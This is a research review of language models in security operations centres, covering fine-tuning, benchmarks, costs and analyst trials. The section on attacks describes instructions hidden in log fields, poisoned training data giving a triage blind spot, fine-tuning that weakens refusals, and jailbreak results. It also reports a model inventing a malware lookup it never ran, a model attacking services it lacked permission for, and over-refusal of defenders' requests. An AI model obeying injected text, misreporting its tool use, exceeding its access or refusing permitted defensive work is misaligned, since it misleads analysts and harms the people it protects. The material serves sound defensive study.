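None of the systems described for assessing policies, drafting or reviewing reports, or filling in notifications used a model fine-tuned for its task. They relied on prompts, and most also used retrieval or a separate check. Negi and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work. Phan and colleagues defined a training loss that would penalise unsupported claims, but they approximated it with prompts and checks instead of training a model on it. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on incidents, but to choose response actions rather than write reports.

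The closest measured result concerns privacy policies, which tell customers how a company uses their data. In *Large Language Models* (2024), Rodriguez and colleagues used models to identify the practices that such policies describe. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.7% to 86.7%, but the larger GPT-4 Turbo reached 91.6% without fine-tuning. GPT-4 Turbo could also process each policy whole, while GPT-3.5 had to process it in pieces, so the difference may be due as much to input length as to model quality.

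## Small specialised models compared with large general ones

GPT-4 Turbo outperformed the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so a team that plans to train its own model should consider the risk that the work may take weeks and a newer general model may then do the job just as well. Developers mostly compared the early specialised models with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, and general models have improved a great deal since then. Fine-tuning is still worth considering for a narrow task that a SOC repeats thousands of times and has labelled examples of. For most other work, the evidence favours a strong general model with retrieval.

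Both general and specialised models can run locally, although developers often cite privacy as a reason to choose a specialised one. Dartmouth's *AI Model Comparisons* describes two general models that organisations can run on their own machines, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B (April 2026). A team that has to keep its data in-house must therefore still decide whether security training adds anything.

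### Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning against larger models

Yang and colleagues compared Cisco's specialised reasoning model with general models of many sizes. Qwen3-8B is the same size as Cisco's model, Llama-3.3-70B has about 9 times as many parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B has 15 times as many. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
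|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE | 75.3 | 54.2 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| CVE to CWE, recent entries | 70.4 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Threat intelligence questions | 69.1 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| Extracting ATT&CK techniques | 49.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 | 28.2 | 57.8 |
| CVSS severity | 85.6 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Questions that take several steps | 41.1 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 64.3 |
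| Broad security exam (SecBench) | 72.5 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.8 |

Cisco's model beat every other model at matching CVE descriptions to CWE classes. This task suits a small specialised model because the input is short, the answer is one label from a fixed list, and public databases contain many thousands of solved examples. Reinforcement learning added 5.8 points to the model's score, and without it the model would have finished behind GPT-OSS-120B.

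The advantage doesn't extend to tasks that need wide knowledge or several steps of reasoning. GPT-5 led by 13 points on the threat intelligence questions and by 23 on the multi-step questions. Even Qwen3-8B, with no special security training, beat Cisco's model on five of the ten security tests in the full comparison, including SecBench by 11 points. Some of the figures look unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B scored 28.2 on extracting techniques while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 47.8, so the larger model may have formatted its answers in a way the scoring program couldn't read.

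Suryanto and colleagues found a similar pattern with RedSage. Their instruction-tuned model scored 76.7% on mapping CVEs to CWEs, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for Qwen3-32B, which ran with its reasoning mode off. But across nine security tests, RedSage averaged 81.3% and GPT-5 86.3%. A final round of preference tuning on general data also lowered RedSage's CVE-to-CWE score to 70.6%, below GPT-5's.

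GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a demanding baseline. OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1-Sol as the replacement.

### When the test questions are in the training data

The CVE-to-CWE test is also especially prone to contamination, because its questions and answers come from public records. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public training sets for test questions in four ways:

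- exact matching looks for the same text;
- n-gram matching looks for shared runs of consecutive words;
- embedding similarity compares meanings, so it can find paraphrases;
- in the last method, a language model checks the matches that embedding similarity found.

The table gives the percentage of each test's questions that each method found in a training set. Alpaca is a general instruction dataset with very little security text.

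| Test and training set | Exact | N-gram | Embedding | Checked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE, in Primus-Reasoning | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| CVSS severity, in Primus-Reasoning | 83.1 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 72.6 |
| Threat intelligence questions, in Primus-Reasoning | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| CyberMetric, in Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 2.2 |

Estimates for the first pair range from 75% to 92%. All four methods detect the known overlap, but none measures it reliably. Embedding similarity matched a third of CyberMetric to Alpaca, but the checking model rejected nearly all of those matches. Security texts share so much vocabulary that unrelated questions can look alike. The checking model, however, seems to undercount. Its figure of 74.9% is too low if 83.1% of the CVE-to-CWE questions really appear word for word.

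The RedSage team removed synthetic conversations whose question scored above 0.9 in similarity to a question in its own benchmark. This filter was looser than Cisco's, which flagged pairs that scored from about 0.75 or 0.8, so more paraphrases could have got through.

A better protection is to test on records that are newer than the training data. The "recent entries" row in Cisco's comparison is meant to do this, using CVE entries from 2025 and GitHub advisories from 2024 and 2025. Every model scored lower on these records. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning dropped by 4.9 points, GPT-OSS-120B by 5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B by 7.7. Cisco's model therefore kept its lead over the two larger open models, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain that lead. GPT-5 dropped by only 2.7 points, which left it practically tied with Cisco's model. Cisco has kept this test private, so others can't check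 it, and nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-5's training data for the older questions.

### Comparisons with the models of 2026

Direct comparisons between small specialised models and the general models of 2026 are rare, and the best ones are on triage. CrowdStrike's tuned model beat Claude Opus 4.6, and Canale's best small Qwen model matched Gemini 4, but both small models had trained on labelled alerts from the same source as the test data. Neither result is a reason to expect that a purchased model with general security training will beat a frontier model on a new network.

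General models also have gaps. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tests models on material from professional certifications. The leading models passed the general IT exams but consistently failed those on particular vendors' procedures and on formal standards for industrial control systems. Larger models did better, with diminishing returns, and small models had improved a great deal in a year. These results weaken the case for large models, and also for fine-tuning, because a team can get some of the same improvement by downloading a newer small model.

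*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that security needs its own foundation models, as programming and finance did. It gives four reasons: the field has its own methods, many decisions are yes-or-no judgments where precision is critical, attackers can manipulate the context, and consumer safety rules block legitimate work. The first two are good reasons to train on a specific task. Training on security text does not obviously help with manipulated context, and AI companies have begun to loosen the safety rules for vetted defenders.

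### Fine-tuning or retrieval

The failures in *CyberCertBench* involve facts written down somewhere, such as in a vendor's manual. Retrieval can supply the right page, and the team can replace it when the vendor updates the manual. *CTI-REALM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which retrieval significantly improved performance on a range of threat intelligence tasks. The model still has to combine the facts, however, and the paper cites another earlier benchmark in which models that scored 70% on knowledge questions scored only 20% to 40% on multi-step adversarial scenarios.

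Google's Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model from April 2025, is an example of what a general model can do with current data. It draws on Google's threat databases and OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. In an example from Burzstein and Tishchenko, it identified Salt Typhoon as a threat actor, which not all models did, and described the group using data from Google's Mandiant unit. It then gave details of the vulnerabilities mentioned in that description and linked them to attackers. Google offered it free to selected organisations for research.

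Sec-Gemini led other models by at least 10.5% on the CVE-to-CWE test. This is hard to compare with Cisco's result, because a model connected to vulnerability databases may be able to find the original record, including its CWE class. That is useful to an analyst looking up a published flaw. For a new, unclassified flaw, the model has to infer the class from the description, and the benchmark score may be a poor measure of how well it does so.

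Long inputs also favour large models. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Choosing an AI Model*, splitting a big file can lose the connections between the stages of an attack, so for such files how much input a model accepts matters more than its raw reasoning ability.

A small model can still combine facts from several documents with some success. On two general tests of this skill, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning scored 60.5 and 54.8, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 65.4 and 59.6. The gap is much smaller than on multi-step security questions, perhaps because the passages supply the facts. A small model with good retrieval could be enough for the clinics' routine questions about their own policies and past cases.

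Fine-tuning is most useful when a task is difficult because of the judgment or format it requires, and when many past decisions show what the team wants. Few organisations have as many labelled alerts as CrowdStrike. The clinics might have a few hundred, many of them closed in a hurry, and would probably benefit more from putting similar past cases into the prompt than from fine-tuning.

### Security versions of frontier models

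Large developers now sell security versions of their own models, most of them designed to find and fix vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, launched in July 2026, finds, verifies and helps fix software flaws. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI Model for Cybersecurity* (2026), its first pilot users were government agencies and trusted partners.

An update in June 2026 made OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable as well as less likely to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

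The newest model in the line has a different emphasis, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as finding and validating exploitable flaws within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which the model works on a hard task surrounded by easily hacked services it has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs and its predecessor in 5.51%. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber above the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. The security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps.

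None of these tests involves sorting alerts, reading threat reports or writing for an auditor. In its *Changelog* for August 2026, OpenAI tells most defenders to start with Daybreak Blue, an access programme that provides general-purpose models.

### Privacy, refusals, speed and fixed versions

An alert from the clinics' portal may contain patients' names, staff accounts and the layout of the internal network. With a local model, none of this has to leave the building. Suryanto and colleagues note that an 8-billion-parameter model such as RedSage can run on consumer graphics cards. The clinics would then have to secure the machine and the prompts and answers stored on it. With an outside provider, they would need a data processing contract. They could remove names before sending an alert, but they might remove a clue as well.

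Refusals can interrupt defensive work. In an example from OpenAI, the default GPT-5.5 blocked a request for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, meant to check that a patch works, while the version for verified defenders completed it. More aggressive requests remain restricted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication, compared with 2% for the defenders' version and 1.5% for the general model. Most SOC analysts never make such requests, so refusals are a smaller problem for triage than these figures suggest.

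A team that runs its own model has more control over what the model refuses, and is also responsible for setting those limits. Cisco's reasoning model refused or safely handled 54% of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions) and 93% with one.

Small models are also faster on the same hardware, because producing each token normally requires reading all the weights from memory. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes. Hardware that reads a terabyte per second could produce at most about 62 tokens per second for one request, so a 500-token answer would take at least 8 seconds, compared with about 70 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. Some large models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, avoid part of this delay by activating only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A small model can also lose its speed advantage if it writes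 thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

Downloaded weights stay the same until the team replaces them, which helps if an auditor asks how the assistant reached a decision last year. Providers eventually retire hosted models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models and three for specialised variants, but notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks. GPT-4.1, on which Tsegai and colleagues tested their triage system AIDA, shuts down on 14 January 2027. Anyone using that set-up will have to test it again on another model.

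Teams that fine-tuned a hosted model are in a worse position. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. It also shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base models. A SOC with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will therefore lose it on 14 January 2027 and be unable to train a replacement the same way. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access in some cases, but downloadable weights now look like the safer basis for fine-tuning.

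### The cost of 10,000 alerts a day

Suppose a SOC sends 10,000 alerts a day to a model, with one request per alert. Each request has 4,000 input tokens, including 3,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and each answer has 500 tokens. The daily total is 40 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens.

TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists that model at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, well above the general GPT-6 models. Cached input, meaning repeated text that the provider has already processed, costs $2 per million. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved vulnerability researchers, so its price serves here only as an upper limit. The other two rows in the table use assumed prices:

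- a general model costs a tenth as much as GPT-6 Cyber, without caching;
- two local servers, one of them a spare, cost $3 an hour each, and their upkeep takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year.

| Set-up | Daily cost, 500-token answers | Daily cost, 5,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | $1,300 | $5,800 |
| GPT-6 Cyber with cached instructions | $764 | $5,264 |
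| General model | $130 | $580 |
| Local 8-billion-parameter model | $226 | $226 |

For short answers, the hosted general model is cheaper than the local one below about 17,400 alerts a day. For long reasoning, the local model is already cheaper, if the servers can handle the load. This comparison leaves out the cost of fine-tuning the local model and testing each new version.

Investigations that search the logs cost more than a single request. At the prices Tsegai and colleagues measured, AIDA would cost about $1,100 a day and their cheapest method about $200.

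The cost of analysts' time can easily outweigh all these differences. If the cheaper model escalates one more alert in every hundred, analysts have 100 extra alerts a day, which costs $1,000 a day at ten minutes per alert and $60 an hour. One missed attack on the patient files could cost far more than running either model for a year.

A SOC could combine the two kinds of model. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University suggest using cheaper models for high-volume, easy steps such as classifying log lines. If the local model handled all 10,000 alerts and passed the hardest 1,000 to a system like AIDA, the total cost would be about $336 a day. Choosing those 1,000 is difficult because a small model's confidence may not help identify them, as with Canale's Qwen models.

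### Talos's test of 66 set-ups

*Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) offers a method for choosing a model for a SOC. Talos, the Cisco threat intelligence group where Bianco works, tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model used ordinary command-line tools to examine the same 80,054 log records from a simulated company, then scored them from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). The logs were synthetic, so a higher score was better.

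In each round, a model did the task four times, instructed in turn to act as a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network analyst and an analyst of individual machines. Talos averaged the four scores, planned five rounds for each combination and took the median of the complete rounds. The cost and time figures included failed attempts and retries, including retries after refusals, so a cheap model that often failed could be expensive to use.

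Talos also measured how far the worst round fell below the median. Suppose a model scores 82, 80, 79, 78 and 40. Its median of 79 looks good, but its worst round is 39 points lower. Another model that scores between 70 and 74 every time might be a better choice for triage, where one bad run can close the alert for a real attack.

More reasoning effort often raised the cost without improving the score, and sometimes lowered the score. A SOC should therefore test the cheaper settings before paying for the highest one.

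The method is more useful than the scores. Every log in the test was synthetic, so a model that called everything synthetic would have got full marks, and the results can't be used to estimate how often a model would doubt genuine records. The test also included no small local models. A team could fix both problems by running the same procedure on its own closed cases, including both attacks and false alarms, and adding a small local model to the comparison.

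A comparison of models should also record what each model did. Elastic, which sells software for security operations centres, stages an intrusion in a working system and logs every tool a model calls, then judges the answers blind. It warns that a model can top public benchmarks and still declare a malicious file clean by inventing a result from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service it never queried. A team can easily catch an invented lookup if it has kept the log of tool calls, but the written answer alone makes it very hard to spot. Elastic rates models from 1 to 10 on each kind of task and advises against any that score 5 or below.

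## Attacks on the assistant and risks created by fine-tuning

A security assistant has to read text that attackers partly write. When an attacker probes the clinics' portal, the server logs the web address they requested, the browser name their software reported and the username they tried, all of which the attacker chose. Phishing emails, file names and published threat reports can also contain an attacker's words. The model receives this material in the same sequence of tokens as the analyst's instructions, so nothing in the input reliably separates the evidence from the instructions.

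Fine-tuning adds other risks because it changes the model's weights. False training examples can cause lasting errors, confidential ones can reappear in the model's answers, and the training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Instructions hidden in logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve without an account on the network or knowledge of the assistant's prompt. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing, added misleading text to one field of each, and asked GPT-4o-mini to label the log, summarise it or recommend a response.

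The added text took one of four forms: a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim to speak for the security team, a forged verdict in the log's own format, or an order made to look like encoded data. The blunt order never changed a label, and the fake encoding failed at every task. The other two often worked. The table gives the success rate of the best of the four attacks, in per cent. Each figure is based on 120 malicious logs.

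| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 96 | 39 |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted data | 17 | 75 | 37 |
| The same, with suspicious phrases removed | 22 | 35 | 21 |
| Fields marked as untrusted, answers limited to fixed choices | 33 | 38 | 20 |

Summaries were the easiest to manipulate because they can mislead by omitting or downplaying the attack, without stating that the log is harmless.

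Pandey and Bhujang report that limiting the answers was the best defence because it cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes the two kinds of text that rarely worked, which a competent attacker would not use. Against the most effective attack, removing suspicious phrases worked about as well as limiting the answers, or better. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together.

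GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the logs were synthetic. But the pattern probably still holds for newer models, because Canale also found that crude orders had almost no effect on Gemini 4, while plausible cover stories sometimes worked.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support its verdict when it judges an alert harmless. Ordinary software could then reject any such verdict that relies only on fields an outsider can write. At the clinics, a maintenance notice in the browser-name field would not be enough to support the verdict, but a work order in the clinics' own system would count as evidence. Fixed limits on which alerts the model may close, such as Canale's, offer some protection when this check fails.

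### Tools that can reach other systems

The assistant in that experiment could only produce text. One that can also log in to other machines is a more valuable target.

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. Binance said the months-long intrusion also involved a fake recruitment process and a tampered download for developers. It has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026).

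The case is a reason to worry about what an internal tool can access, but it is not evidence about fine-tuned security assistants or about how often hidden instructions succeed. A SOC can limit the damage by giving its assistant a separate account that can read logs but not change anything, and by requiring a person to approve actions such as disconnecting a server.

### False reports in retrieval and training

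An attacker can also publish a false threat report and wait for defenders to collect it. If the report enters the retrieval collection, the search program may select it because it closely matches the analyst's question, and the model may then repeat its claims. In Qian's experiment, the closest test of this attack, the models nearly always accepted a false sentence planted in a report. But Qian put the sentence directly into the input, so the experiment did not test whether a search would have found it.

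The team can delete a false report from a retrieval collection once somebody notices it. It can also store the source and date of every passage, and require a second, independent source before blocking an address or naming an attacker. Copies of the same report on other sites should not count as independent.

The effect of false text in the training data is harder to remove because it is spread through the weights. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, lists data cleaning among the defences. Cleaning can remove garbled or duplicated pages but would probably miss a well-written false report.

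Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried to build a triage model with a hidden blind spot. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on short synthetic alerts, then repeated the training with about 100 added malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. The table shows, in per cent, each model's accuracy on the ordinary test alerts and the share of Alice's malicious alerts it dismissed.

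| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks dismissed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Correct labels | 96 | 20 | 86 | 71 |
| With false labels for Alice | 82.7 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a large improvement while ignoring one user's attacks. There is also a simpler explanation for their results, because the untuned Qwen's score of 17.3% and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious, and both poisoned models called every alert harmless. The poisoned models would then have dismissed every user's attacks, and a basic recall test would have exposed them. The dismissal rate for other users' malicious alerts would settle the question,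 but the paper doesn't report it.

The correctly trained Qwen is a warning in itself. It was 86% accurate and still dismissed 71% of Alice's attacks, with no attacker involved.

Targeted poisoning remains a credible threat. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite earlier research in which the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as models and training sets grew. They also cite work in which hidden behaviour survived later safety training, so a team can't rely on further training with clean data to repair a suspect model.

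The risk extends to policy advice. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a chatbot that researchers fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad security advice. They chose fine-tuning over a prompt because users would find it harder to get around the behaviour by rewording their questions.

Before adopting a fine-tuned model, a SOC should find out who trained it and on what data, and measure recall separately for different users, machines and alert types. It can also change only the username in known malicious alerts and check whether the verdict changes. This test would reveal a blind spot for a tested username, but not one triggered by a phrase that nobody thought to test.

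### Confidential data in a tuned model

The clinics' old case notes would make useful training examples, but they contain patients' names, stolen passwords and details of the network. After several training passes over a distinctive passage, the model may be able to complete it word for word. Anyone who can query the model or has a copy of its weights might then recover text they could not open in the case system.

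*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) reports 370 tests of "sensitive information disclosure" on each of four open models. The models failed 15% to 19% of the tests before fine-tuning on security text and 56% to 63% afterwards.

These figures give little evidence of whether a model fine-tuned on case notes would reveal them. The tests mostly asked the models to fill in or continue published text, such as newspaper articles and *Harry Potter*, which they could have seen long before the security training. Another test checked for a kind of image link that can carry data out of a conversation. None of the tests tried to extract the fine-tuning data. Training on malware descriptions is unlikely to have improved the models' recall of *Harry Potter*, so the tuned models may simply have answered more of the requests.

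A team can measure the risk more directly by planting invented secrets in its training data. For example, it might add a note containing a random six-digit patient number. After training, the team uses the model to calculate how probable each of the million possible numbers is in that note, and ranks them. If the model has not memorised the note, the planted number should rank at a random position. If the planted number ranks first, real numbers that appeared as often in the training data are probably at risk too.

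The safest course is to leave confidential details out of the training data. The clinics could replace names and addresses with placeholders, remove repeated notes and train on the reasoning in each case. Because a model's weights cannot check a user's permissions, the clinics could keep the originals in a retrieval system that does.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train general models to refuse requests for things like working malware, but later fine-tuning can undo this training, even unintentionally. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) cites earlier research for one explanation, that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The model refuses if its response begins with an apology, but tends to comply if it starts answering directly.

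Suppose a SOC trains a model on 10,000 examples that all start with a verdict or a technical explanation. The training makes such openings more likely for every request, including harmful ones. This may weaken the model's refusals, which depend on how a response begins, even though the SOC never taught the model to help attackers.

Researchers disagree about how much harm ordinary training data does. *DataRx* (2026) cites an earlier study in which well-meaning users were considered unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, and reports experiments suggesting that this underestimates the risk. Mixing a few examples of safe behaviour into the training data is now a common defence. It appears to work better when those examples resemble the task data in content and format, so a triage model may need refusals written as triage answers.

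### CyberLLMInstruct and a second test

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on its dataset of 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers, then tested them against OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is best, while its accuracy on security quiz questions rose.

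ElZemity and colleagues then repeated the work with a different testing tool. The team and training data were the same, so only the measurement is independent, although they describe the repeat as independent validation. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, and averaged five runs for each result. The table gives the range of failure rates across the four models, in per cent.

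| What the tests tried | Before tuning | Tuned on the original data | Tuned on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 7.8–9.5 | 63.2–72.0 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Requests for malware and prompts for toxic text | 11.8–14.0 | 69.5–75.0 | 11.0–12.8 |
| False claims and invented software packages | 14.9–17.6 | 72.9–77.5 | 19.0–22.4 |

The damage is large and consistent, but the training data makes this close to a worst case. About 35% of the examples concern malware, and another 25% concern phishing and similar deception. Many describe how to carry out an attack but don't include working code. Training a model on thousands of direct answers to such requests in effect teaches it not to refuse them, so the results don't show what would happen to a model tuned on CVE records or closed alerts.

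Another model reworded each training example, adding warnings, legal limits and a defensive purpose while keeping the technical content. This removed nearly all the damage, though failures on false claims stayed slightly above their original level. ElZemity and colleagues claim that the method preserves technical usefulness, but they did not measure how accurately models trained on the reworded data perform security tasks.

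### Cisco's safety tests

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct did much better than these results might suggest. Weerawardhena and colleagues gave it 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The model refused or safely answered 92% of them, although it had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. This rose to 99% with LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests and answers.

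In a later test by Yang and colleagues at Cisco, the same model passed 95%, compared with 62.75% for Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning a model for security evidently doesn't have to make it less safe than its general counterpart.

The difference from *CyberLLMInstruct* probably comes partly from the training data, since Cisco deliberately included little security material in its instruction data. The tests also differ. HarmBench covers subjects such as hate speech and fraud as well as malware, and Weerawardhena and colleagues used it to test simple harmful requests. They had not trained the model to resist jailbreaks or hidden instructions, and HarmBench is a poor measure of how the model would handle a misleading log.

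Safety also depends partly on protections outside the weights. Cisco supplies the Instruct model with a built-in system prompt, which users can change or override, and the later test included that prompt. Cisco's reasoning model did far better with such a prompt than without one, and when LlamaGuard was added as well, it failed only 7 of the 400 requests. A SOC that runs the model on its own servers can enforce both protections, but an attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

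### When refusals get in the way of defence

ElZemity and colleagues tried to make their data safer by having a language model reword it, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama-3 70B either refused or were impractical to use at the scale they needed. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because it had fewer safeguards.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests (Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%). They refused 43.8% of requests for help securing systems against attack and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none for log analysis. These figures count vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer.

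Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Rewording those requests to remove the mention lowered the rate to 13.7%, though they may also have been riskier to begin with. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate such statements with attackers' excuses. This is a particular problem for automated assistants, whose standing instructions often include a statement that they have permission.

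Newer models rarely refuse plainly legitimate questions. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous questions. The share fell to 57.8% when the conversation began with invented refusals and rose to 81.0% when it began with invented acceptances.

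In a smaller set of 75 questions, the models answered 199 of 200 benign requests when asked directly, but only 180 after a conversation that worked through the task in steps. Investigating an incident with an assistant also involves a long conversation, so tests with single questions may underestimate how often refusals interrupt it. The same models fully answered 246 of 400 direct requests that experts had rated ambiguous or high-risk, so they refused some defenders while giving substantial help with requests that could serve an attacker.

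Simply making models refuse less would worsen the second problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or stated purpose. The criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Under these criteria, a model could explain how a piece of malware survives a reboot but refuse to write an improved version. Some requests would remain borderline, such as one for a working exploit, which can be used to test a patch or to attack an unpatched system.

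Access controls can help with those cases. A provider can offer a less restricted model to vetted defenders and withdraw it after misuse, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. The clinics have little reason to give up refusals, but a malware laboratory has a stronger case for a less restricted model, ideally one that only its analysts can use. To check a tuned model, either could run a set of harmful requests and a set from its analysts' past work before and after training, then compare the refusal rates.

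## How analysts use the assistants

Refusal rates and accuracy scores measure the model alone, but in most SOCs an analyst reads its output before anyone acts on it. She may correct the model's mistakes, or make mistakes she would have avoided without the model. Only tests with people can measure the net effect.

### What analysts ask for

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 in their everyday work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. About 31% of the queries were about commands, usually what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with wording, such as rephrasing an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. At the clinics, an analyst working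 this way would paste in the command that the portal's shell had run, read the explanation and then decide whether to escalate.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to keep the decision. That is plausible, but the study's set-up also discouraged analysts from asking for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it rarely had enough information to judge an alert. An assistant that investigates alerts itself gives a verdict without being asked, so the 4% figure is a poor guide to how analysts would treat it.

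Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day to more than 30. One analyst made about 600 queries, while 13 others stopped after a month or two. The study did not measure speed or accuracy, but CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, stated that this way of working frees up time for more valuable tasks.

### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft measured speed and accuracy in randomised trials of Security Copilot, an assistant built into its security software. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 149 people without security expertise in October 2023 and 147 security professionals the following winter. Half of each group had the assistant. All participants worked on two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one with a hijacked email account. They answered multiple-choice questions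 about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

The table gives average scores without and with Copilot.

| Task | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (out of 5) | 2.87 → 3.84 | 3.54 → 3.97 |
| Facts of the incident (out of 5) | 2.88 → 3.59 | 3.15 → 3.13 |
| Choosing a response (out of 5) | 2.70 → 3.87 | 2.95 → 2.97 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 5.89 → 10.61 | 4.67 → 6.95 |

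Across the multiple-choice questions, novices scored 35% higher with Copilot and professionals 7% higher. Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the people without Copilot would have needed to reach the same accuracy. By this measure, Copilot saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%. But professionals using Copilot were 26% slower at choosing a response. The researchers suspect this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

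With Copilot, novices matched the professionals overall and did better at choosing a response. This may be partly because the tasks suited the tool. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were closely tied to Copilot's abilities, and that real work would fit those abilities less well. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools.

The gains in the written summaries are harder to interpret. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the score may partly measure Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's understanding. A language model counted the key facts but did not check for false ones. A summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would therefore have scored higher than an error-free summary with six, although the second would be much safer to send to a regulator.

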